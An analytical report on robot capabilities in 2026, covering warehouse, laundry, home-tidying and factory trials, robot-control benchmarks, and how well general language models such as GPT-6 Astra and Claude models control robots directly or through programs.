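Amazon's Vulcan, the warehouse arm at the top of Epoch AI's scale, picks items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip to the item, so it can handle both a bottle and a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain found that it picks and stows at close to human speed and, because it takes no breaks, handles more items than a person over a long period. The arm works in an area closed to people and can move only a short way up, down or sideways, so it depends on a warehouse built around it.

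Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers at Gap's warehouses, apparently faster than people do. It costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee has to bring it to the right place before it can start.

A company may stop using a robot soon after deploying it. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms, in October 2025. According to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon was no longer using the system by February 2026, although it would use the underlying technology elsewhere. Amazon is also developing FAR-1, a new and more general model for robots. *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own tests. Those comparisons measured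 how well the models interpret images, so they give little idea of how often an arm running FAR-1 would drop an object.

The best evidence that robots can handle cloth comes from the startup DYNA Robotics. Its robot folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. It also folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients of a laundry, and 99% of them passed a quality check. About 2,000 failed, but a badly folded towel is easy to refold. An improved version folds about 40 shirts an hour, in different fabrics and sizes. DYNA has shown its robots folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, so they don't depend on one particular room, though they do need a steady supply of similar items.

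Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour on video, getting more than 95% right at about a quarter of a worker's speed. It handled cardboard boxes roughly and spread plastic packages flat so a scanner could read their barcodes. No demonstration showed it handling other kinds of package.

### Factory lines

Plugging in a cable is hard for a robot because the cable twists and sags. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to insert connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. A research robot that plugged in four kinds of rigid connector, such as a USB stick, succeeded every time but took 27 seconds for each.

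Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. It has been tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

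It is hard to tell how good 96% is without knowing what counted as one task. If a task was placing a single bracket, the robot would get all ten brackets in a set right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). At an assumed 60 brackets an hour, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. If each mistake took five minutes to fix, one attendant could look after at most five robots. That might be tolerable in a trial, but a production line that stops for every missing bracket needs a much higher success rate.

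DeepMind also tested the model in the lab on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 80% would count as 100%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report on the release, gives some of the actual rates. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Progress is evidently fast, but the robot still failed at sweeping about half the time.

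### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Homes are harder because nobody arranges them for a robot. The best test so far came in September 2026. Figure's chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its humanoid to work in them without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Adcock also posted four hours of video.

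*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in strangers' homes. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is probably a bit larger, since trials in the same home have a lot in common.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the test gave no partial credit and counted a single safety intervention as a failure. Tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding hadn't appeared in the data for those chores. Figure had already trained the robot to do the chores in other places, so Helix 2.5 showed transfer to new homes and objects but not to new tasks.

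A robot that clears a whole room only 56% of the time can still handle each object quite well. With 14 toys, it would reach that rate by putting each one away correctly about 96% of the time (0.96¹⁴). Rivière and Denain think that a home robot would find a large market if it could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. To clear the room 90% of the time, the robot would have to cut its failure rate per toy from 4% to about 0.75%, more than a fivefold improvement. Much of that improvement could come from noticing failures and trying again. In one video, the robot missed the last item, changed its angle and tried again.

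Figure attributes most of the success to Index, its large collection of recordings of human behaviour. A policy with the same design and chore data, but without Index, succeeded only 9% of the time. However, that policy started from random settings, while many developers start from a model already trained on internet images and text, so this comparison exaggerates the advantage over normal practice. A comparison with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, is more useful because Helix 02 did start from such a model. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much chore data, and Helix 02 had needed data from the place where Figure tested it.

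智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that one tidying run took Figure's robot about a minute and a half, while folding four towels took more than five minutes.

Physical Intelligence has reported higher success rates for laundry, in easier conditions. Its robots folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items, such as jeans, 75% of the time. They took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. In a video from Figure, a humanoid loads and unloads a dishwasher for four minutes without help. In another, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom together in two minutes. Each video shows a single run, so neither shows how often the robots succeed.

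### Combining old skills in new ways

Robots would be more useful if they could also do chores nobody had taught them. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is the best-documented attempt to make this possible. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, such as making espresso. They report a rate of 60% to 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them.

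The robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and spun a desk fan, although the company had collected no data on any of these short tasks. It failed at longer ones, such as the air-fryer task, until a person had coached it through each stage.

In the shirt-folding test, ten experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, tried to fold shirts by remote control with a pair of large industrial arms that none of them had used for this task before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding anything. It also used a different technique from the one it had learned on smaller robots. Operators of the small arms usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the large arms' grippers straight down, which suited those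 arms better.

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed many more of the instructions than earlier models did. The test scored the share of instructions followed, so a robot could score well without finishing many whole jobs.

Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks were really new. Their dataset is so large that it may contain related movements under other names, and similar kitchen appliances appeared in human videos and in other people's robot data. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, since a robot that can recombine old skills saves its owner from collecting new data. That is true for the owner, but it matters for forecasting because recombination stops working when a job requires a movement that isn't in the data at all.

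Generalist's 99% success rate for GEN-1 is for practised tasks, after training on about an hour of robot data for each. That is better than 90%, but it isn't evidence that GEN-1 could do 99% of new tasks.

### Jobs that still defeat robots

Robots had made little progress on furniture assembly when Rivière and Denain reviewed it in February 2026. The closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that held the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in position while a person put in all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. A full assembly also involves brackets, tools and a long plan in which an early mistake may only become obvious near the end.

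More videos show robots cooking, but the robots aren't much more capable. Zippy, a pair of robotic arms, cooks meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. Other robots have made an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich. No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad. A robot also can't pause its cooking to work out what went wrong, because the food keeps burning.

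Cables are much harder for robots to handle inside a computer than outside it. DeepMind's earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel and unplugged them. Inside the case, the robot's hand has to fit into a cramped space and may block the robot's view, and the cables have to go around other parts. No robot had tried to wire a whole PC and get it to start.

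Robots remain unreliable at small, precise movements even after a lot of training. A DeepMind robot trained to lace shoes on 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time. A ByteDance robot got laces through the eyelets 83% of the time, at about a fifth of human speed.

### Low scores on unfamiliar tasks

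Robots look much less capable in two recent simulated tests. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulates robot arms with five-fingered hands and 123 touch sensors on each hand. In each of six families of tasks, a policy gets 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, but only eight of a fifth. For example, it might learn to press the buttons on a desk lamp and a phone, and then have to press the power button on a monitor.

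The best of six policies overall, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of trials, with 100 trials on each of 30 tasks. Its success rate was 27.5% on the well-practised tasks and 12.3% on the six tasks with only eight demonstrations. Another policy did best on those six, at 14.7%, but the difference could be due to chance. Practice on related tasks raised π0.5's success rate on the six only from about 8% to 12%.

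The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. The best policy on the unfamiliar dishwasher knob turned it 67% of the time. On tasks that involved fitting two parts together with both hands, no policy succeeded more than 5.3% of the time, even with 50 demonstrations.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested the common sense of five general policies. Each policy controlled an arm with a two-fingered gripper in simulated rooms, with no training on the test's tasks. Each task had 500 or 1,000 different set-ups.

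| Task | Best policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object surrounded by clutter | 18.0% |
| Pick up an object hidden under others | 14.0% |
| Pick up an object inside a container, such as a drawer | 0% |
| Pack objects surrounded by clutter | 12.1% |
| Pack objects hidden under others | 14.2% |
| Grasp an object by the right part, such as a hot pan's handle | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks in order of size | 0.2% |
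| Lift the mug that has a ball under it | 0.3% |

Guru and colleagues kept only set-ups that a planning program could solve when it knew where everything was, so the arm was physically capable of these tasks and the failures were due to control. The robots picked up the target less than half as often when five or more objects were near it as when none were, mostly because they went for the wrong object. A system that combined a vision-language model with conventional planning did nearly twice as well as the best policy at picking from clutter, although clutter also lowered its success rate.

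These scores understate what the best robots could do in late 2026. Both tests used π0.5, not its successor π0.7, and neither included Helix 2.5 or Gemini Robotics 2.5. The mug task was nearly impossible for the tested policies because they couldn't use what they had seen a moment earlier. π0.7 has a short visual memory, and Ai and colleagues found that it could keep track of mugs while swapping them around. All five policies in the common-sense test also did their final training on the same dataset, in which clutter and hidden objects are rare. Better data might fix a good part of the problem without a new method.

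### How a robot can score 99% on one test and 14% on another

Most of the difference between test results comes from whether the tests count single steps or finished jobs. If a robot does each step of a ten-step job correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole job about 90% of the time. If unfamiliar objects cut its success at each step to 82%, it completes the job only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). The decline would therefore look moderate in a test that counted steps but severe in one that counted finished jobs.

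Task length can't explain all of the difference in success rates, since pressing a monitor's power button is a short task and π0.5 managed it only 20% of the time. The robot had seen only eight demonstrations of the task, and four out of five trials changed the camera, lighting, physics or object positions. By contrast, GEN-1 had about an hour of data on each task, and DYNA's robot folds the same kinds of towel all day. The type of hand also matters, because a policy that controls two hands with many joints can fail in far more ways than one that opens and closes a gripper.

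Companies also prefer to publish tasks that their robots can do, while researchers want tests that current robots fail. Both choices are honest, but they put a company's 99% and a benchmark's 14% at opposite ends of the range of difficulty. The scores would be easier to interpret if tests changed one condition at a time. *RoboSynChallenge* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that does this with real arms, varying the tablecloth, the lighting, the objects and their positions, and adding two, four or eight distracting items.

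### Epoch's ratings, updated

Rivière and Denain published their ratings in February 2026. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the later results.

| Task | February rating | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Same |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | Same |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Same level, with better transfer to new homes and new arms |
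| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Same level, with better transfer to new homes |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Same |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Same level, but with one important gap filled |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits in lab | Same |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Same |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Same |
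| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Arguably up one level |
| Assembling furniture | Early research stage | Same |

Cooking has the best case for moving up. In February, people still had to prepare the ingredients, and no robot had tried to learn new recipes from a few examples. π0.7 can peel vegetables and slice a courgette, and it can use an air fryer or toast a bagel when a person talks it through the steps. This starts to address the missing ability to learn new recipes, but it isn't the same as learning to make carbonara after bolognese.

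Rivière and Denain found no robot that could take a full trash bag out of an indoor bin. π0.7 can now replace the bag in a bin, but taking out the trash also requires closing the bag and carrying it outside without spilling anything.

Helix 2.5 doesn't raise the rating for bedrooms or laundry to pilot deployment, because Figure was testing its robot in rented homes and no household was relying on it. Going from one prepared home to 30 unfamiliar ones is a big step, but the levels are too broad to reflect it.

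### Is transfer more important than speed?

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle and speed a secondary one. For homes, the evidence since February supports them. A robot can take half an hour to fold the laundry and still be useful if its owner is out, but not if it needs retraining for every new duvet. Helix 2.5 tidied a room in a minute and a half but fails 44% of the time, so making it faster would help little.

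Transfer matters less to an employer who can control what the robot encounters. DYNA's towel-folding robot would gain little from being able to make a bed. It needs to fold towels reliably, and the Mercedes-Benz trial lacked reliability too. More varied training data may improve transfer without improving reliability enough. Completing 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes is a great achievement in transfer, but a robot with that success rate is still far too unreliable to work alone.

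Speed matters again at large scale. If robots work 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, replacing a person on an eight-hour shift takes about 1.2 of them. At a tenth of human speed, it takes four. For a single laundry, the slower robots are a cost problem, but an AI that needs the work of a million people would need 4 million robots instead of 1.2 million, and building the extra ones adds to the supply delay in T(robots). Some jobs, such as supplying a moving production line, also have a fixed pace, so a robot that falls behind can't catch up by working through the night.

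## Whether general AI models can control robots themselves

The robots in the last two sections mostly ran on models trained on robot data. A general AI model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is not built mainly for robots but might be able to control one without that training. If so, each new release would also improve robots, and T(control), the date when control is good enough, would depend less on how fast companies can record people doing tasks such as folding towels.

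### Four ways to connect a language model to a robot

The idea of using general AI models to control robots is older than ChatGPT. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a chore such as cleaning up a spill into steps. Other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part. A year later, Google trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), but its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

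For Anthropic's study of July 2026, Berman and colleagues connected twelve language models to robots in four ways.

- In direct control, the model chooses every movement. For an arm, it receives a camera image and force readings and replies with seven numbers that describe how the gripper should move. The arm moves, and the model gets a new image. For a legged robot, the numbers set the forces at the joints.
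- In programmatic control, the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into movements. The program then runs without the model.
- The model can train a policy by reinforcement learning. It writes the reward formula, designs the network, sets the training schedule and installs the result.
- The model can steer a policy that somebody else has trained, with commands such as a walking speed and direction, or an instruction to a VLA.

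Direct control is the only one of these methods that requires the model to run fast enough to control the robot's movements as they happen. In the others, a faster program handles the fine movements.

### Anthropic's study of July 2026

General AI models mostly failed when they controlled a simulated robot arm directly. Berman and colleagues tested them on 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of 200 trials, and many of the others never succeeded. The newer models often moved the gripper to the right object, and sometimes grasped it, before failing.

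Legged robots were even harder to control. Language models are hundreds of times too slow to balance one in real time, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model chose its next command. Even with these pauses, no model got the G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. Several models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test ran.

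Some small additions to the interface made a large difference. Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the camera image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects barely helped. A compass reading helped every model tested with the four-legged robot. The models' vision was apparently good enough, but they kept losing track of where things were.

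The models could steer a ready-made walking policy to find a marked table and sometimes to get through a maze. They did worse on a real robot in Anthropic's offices, where none of them completed a loop of the corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead but judged it to be out of the way, then steered the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door.

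### Project Fetch

AI models did much better at programming a robot than at moving one. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, worked in two teams to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it.

In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands. The four tasks that both human teams had completed, which included connecting to the robot's camera and laser scanner, had taken 361 minutes for the team without Claude and 181 minutes for the team with it. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the same tasks over three trials, and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude.

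The AI still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it roughly towards home, but couldn't correct the ball's path as it rolled. People managed this with a hand-held controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. By June 2026, AI had taken over much of the setup that used to fill a roboticist's first day, but it still couldn't do the part that required quick reactions to a moving object.

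### The tests of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within days an employee used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The fifth attempt was very good. Williams reports that Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. In the benchmark, Astra controlled the robot directly by specifying where the gripper should go.

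Astra's precision was poor. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), it put a red block in a bowl in 19 out of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two out of 20. When it had to send 50 commands a second to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, the run lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

The clearest measure of progress since then comes from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company that runs the same 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had unfolded the shirt in 143 attempts.

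The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on a real robot arm in October and on a simulated G1 humanoid in November. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice episodes per task and let it keep only the notes and code it had written. The model was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

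The tasks varied widely in difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model succeeded every time at walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

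Whole jobs were harder again. Robots' Last Exam is a simulated test in which a model has to make bubble tea, brew a latte or ring up shopping without step-by-step instructions. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that nine models each tried 16 jobs with a two-armed robot on wheels, and none of them finished any. (With one attempt at each job, zero out of 16 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 19%.)

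The same models also tried the jobs with a pair of free-floating grippers, with no arm or base. Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. Having a body with joints was enough to eliminate these successes, so understanding the job was only part of the difficulty. Errors also accumulated. Opus 5.5 completed nearly half of 80 separate steps when each began from a correct position, but in a real job each step begins with any errors left by the previous one.

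### Where dedicated policies still win

RoboColiseum is a simulated benchmark of 78 tasks that ran four general models through the same control software. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, nearly a tie. The general models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a dedicated policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

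Most of Astra's failures involved controlling the robot's fingers. Astra could move a robot's base, trunk and arms together to pick up litter, but with a multi-fingered hand it couldn't lift a bowl or take a book from a full shelf. It picked up a phone and a network cable but couldn't line up either with its socket. In another task it recognised a cooking pot but grasped it badly until someone added a hint to use the handles.

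The article is promotional, and RoboColiseum's owners want developers to submit their models. But the pattern matches the puzzle piece and dishwasher examples, and a test designed to make general models look good would be unlikely to show them losing at manipulation.

### One model, three interfaces

The data company Toloka tested how much a robot's performance depends on the connection between the model and the robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). It used one real two-armed robot, and the main comparison used one model, GPT-6 Astra. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object in one container. In the harder one, it had to choose the right object out of three and the right container out of two. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

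Astra first wrote a conventional program that detected the objects, built a three-dimensional scene and planned the arm's path. The program succeeded 60% of the time on the easier test and 30% on the harder one. It usually identified the right object but failed on odd shapes, such as clamps, which it had no instructions for handling. Astra succeeded in 25% of the easier scenes when it chose from a menu of ready-made movements using written descriptions, and in 90% of the harder scenes when it controlled the arm itself using visual input.

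Twenty scenes is a small test, but the gap between 30% and 90% is too big to be luck (the 95% Wilson intervals are about 15% to 52% and 70% to 97%). Direct control was the best way to use a language model here, at least for picking things up and putting them down, though it had been the worst in July.

### How Playground's index works

The company Playground combines results from many benchmarks into one rating for each policy, much as chess ratings combine games against different opponents. Its Robot Intelligence Index follows this rule:

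odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

General AI models now rank first and second in the index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated robot policy. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051, compared with about 1,250 for π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and Astra's lead of about 800 points means odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor.

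Playground reports that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. The rating gained about 380 points in the recent period and 150 in the earlier one, which makes the recent monthly pace ten times faster. Most of the recent gain came from Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days. Dedicated robot models continued to improve at the slower pace.

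"Ninefold" here refers to the odds of winning a comparison, which can rise a lot when ability rises a little. If one policy completes 12% of the tasks on every benchmark and another completes 10%, the first always wins, though it is hardly more useful. Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, which is a better guide. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. By this measure too, progress has sped up about ninefold.

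Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits if developers believe that the rankings are changing quickly. That is a reason to treat the headline with some care, but XDOF's doubling on real arms also supports it.

### Does general progress bring robot control with it?

Playground also compared 21 language models' robot ratings with their scores on coding benchmarks. Models that score higher on coding usually have higher robot ratings (rank correlation 0.81), which makes sense when models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction barely changes these gaps. Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points in the robot index.

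Playground believes the leading laboratories have started to train their models specifically for robots, though its public data can't confirm this. Ilie and colleagues had said in June that Claude's gains in robotics came from general scaling, without any concerted effort to improve its robotics skills. Both claims could be true if they apply to different models.

If robot skill improves with general ability, without special training, then anyone who predicts better language models should also predict better robot control. If it takes special training, someone has to choose to do it, and the AI laboratories might face the same shortage of data about contact and force as everyone else. They would still have far more computing power than most robotics companies, and a model that already writes good code.

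### How much of the change came from better models

July's 5.5% and Toloka's 90% came from different tasks and interfaces, so the models may not explain the whole difference. A few comparisons change only one thing at a time. The table shows each as odds (successes divided by failures), because a rise from 6% to 32% is hard to compare directly with one from 30% to 90%.

| What changed | Success rates | Change in odds |
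|---|---|---|
| The model: GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, XDOF's 16 tasks | 19.6% to 41.2% | 2.9 times |
| A tool: Mythos Preview gets a cursor, ten kitchen tasks | 6% to 32% | About 7 times |
| The interface: Astra's program or Astra itself, Toloka's harder test | 30% and 90% | 21 times |
| The task: puzzle piece or block in bowl, both with Astra | 10% and 95% | About 170 times |

The choice of task matters most by far, followed by the interface and then the model upgrade, although the upgrade covers only two months and would look larger if measured from July. RoboColiseum's trials show how fragile an interface can be. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, Astra made an average of 35.6 planning decisions, up from 16.7. Without a record of its earlier actions, it put a block in a box in only two of four layouts, while the full system succeeded in all four. In both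 failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same useless movement.

Better models also make better interfaces possible. In July, a camera view from behind the robot helped Mythos Preview a lot but slightly hurt Opus 4.6. Direct control of an arm may have gone from the worst choice to the best because Astra was the first model able to use it. The contributions of models and interfaces therefore can't be separated cleanly, and a model that seems incapable today may become useful with one new tool.

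The effect of extra time is harder to assess. Berman and colleagues found that longer reasoning made little difference to most models, but repeated attempts helped. Newer models improved more than older ones from one attempt to the next, although their first attempts at simple control tasks were mostly no better. Artificial Analysis allowed practice, and Fable 5.2 spent about five hours on each job in Robots' Last Exam. Programming and file handling made up 38% of its tool requests there, while GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models made no such requests.

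### Speed and cost

GPT-6.2 Astra takes an average of 10.1 seconds to produce each prediction, down from 15 for GPT-6 Astra. The robot arm waits during each prediction, so a task with ten predictions includes more than a minute and a half of waiting. The model would have to be about five times faster to keep an arm moving smoothly in two-second chunks. This gap is much smaller than the factor of 200 to 400 for balancing a legged robot, and it shrank by a third in two months.

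Playground found that the best general model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, so a model that almost always succeeded would cost roughly $12 per completed task, even if it were no faster or cheaper to run. Toropov paid about $5 an attempt for simpler work.

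Even $5 is far too much to pay for putting an object in a box. A person who earns $20 an hour and places one every ten seconds costs less than six cents per object. Paying $5 could make sense for rare work, such as resetting a jammed machine an hour's drive away, which would otherwise take a technician's whole afternoon.

Controlling a robot over the internet has other drawbacks. Zeyu Shen, a researcher at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot itself, so a robot would still need a small local model in case the connection failed. Isola adds that the link between the AI and the robot could be vulnerable to hackers.

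### Using a slow model to produce fast movements

A general model can be useful without controlling a robot's every movement, by supervising a faster policy, writing a program, or training a new policy. Some evidence supports each approach.

Supervision had mixed results in July. Berman and colleagues had a VLA called MolmoAct propose each movement of the arm, and a language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model made MolmoAct worse on familiar tasks. Mythos Preview hurt performance more than the older Opus 4.5 because it overruled good suggestions too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never do alone, several models had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Supervision is therefore useful if the language model does not overrule good suggestions. In a later study, Astra and π0.5 together succeeded at 48% of a subset of RoboDojo,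 according to Le Fil Robotique's summary, *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

Programs written by AI models are already fairly good at narrow tasks. Robots' Last Exam checked its simulator by having GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. Astra tuned the programs in simulation, and they then ran unchanged on real arms. They succeeded 85.6% of the time, and the success rate for each task was only 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. The programs called the model at set moments to locate things, but ordinary software produced the movements.

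It is unclear how much general AI models depend on human preparation to control robots. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a system that let models write robot code from low-level commands. Models working alone did badly without ready-made functions for actions such as grasping. When a supervising model combined several candidate programs, the result matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

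Training a policy would be the most valuable of the three. Once trained, a small network runs on the robot fifty times a second and costs almost nothing per movement. If it costs $10,000 to have a general model produce a policy that handles a million objects, that adds one cent per object. In July, the models had four hours to train a policy that would make a legged robot stand up. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies, but no model got the humanoid off the floor. The test gave them 32 simulated copies of the robot by default, while human researchers run thousands, so it probably understates what a model could do with that many.

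### The argument that general models could bypass robot training

In an essay on her Substack, Amelia Michael argues that forecasts based on the growth of robot data could miss a sudden jump. Until recently, Michael writes, better language models did little for robots. Robot policies use small models to recognise objects and parse instructions (π0's had three billion parameters), and once a model can recognise the cup on the table, a more capable one doesn't help the robot move its hand more steadily.

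This could change in two ways if general models become capable enough. They might control robots themselves, either alone or by calling on faster policies. Or they might transform how people train robot policies, by building far more realistic simulations, inferring the movement data that ordinary video lacks, or inventing better training methods. In the most extreme version, a robotics company could have a newly released model build a near-perfect simulation, then use it to train a highly capable robot without collecting much new data. Progress would then be faster than the existing trend, and forecasts extrapolated from hours of teleoperation would be too pessimistic.

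In autumn 2026, Astra and Fable overtook dedicated robot policies on several benchmarks within weeks of release, which nobody had predicted from the size of robot datasets. There are also early signs that general models can help build simulations and control programs for robots. 机器之心 describes a researcher who gave Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and estimated the physical properties for a working simulation. Toropov says one person now needs a couple of evenings to build a control program that used to take several people months.

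The main objection is that robotics research needs feedback from real machines, which is slow. An AI can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but it can't find out whether a gripper will tear a bag by thinking about bags. Someone has to run the robot, put everything back and run it again. Michael accepts that progress may depend on data that people can gather only through tedious real-world work, and takes the small effect of coding agents on robotics so far as possible evidence for this. (Michael also allows that ordinary VLA training might succeed first, which would make the bypass irrelevant.)

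The objection is right about simulation. Astra's programs scored around ten points lower on the real arms than in the simulator, even though the tasks were simple and the simulator's developers had carefully matched it to those arms. Removing the last failures will take trials on real robots.

But real trials are sometimes faster than the objection suggests. XDOF's six robot stations can together run 480 a day. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or just over six days at that rate. If the policy needs ten rounds of changes and a full test after each, testing would take about two months. With 60 stations, it would take less than a week. For short tasks that someone can reset quickly, the delay depends largely on how many robots a company owns.

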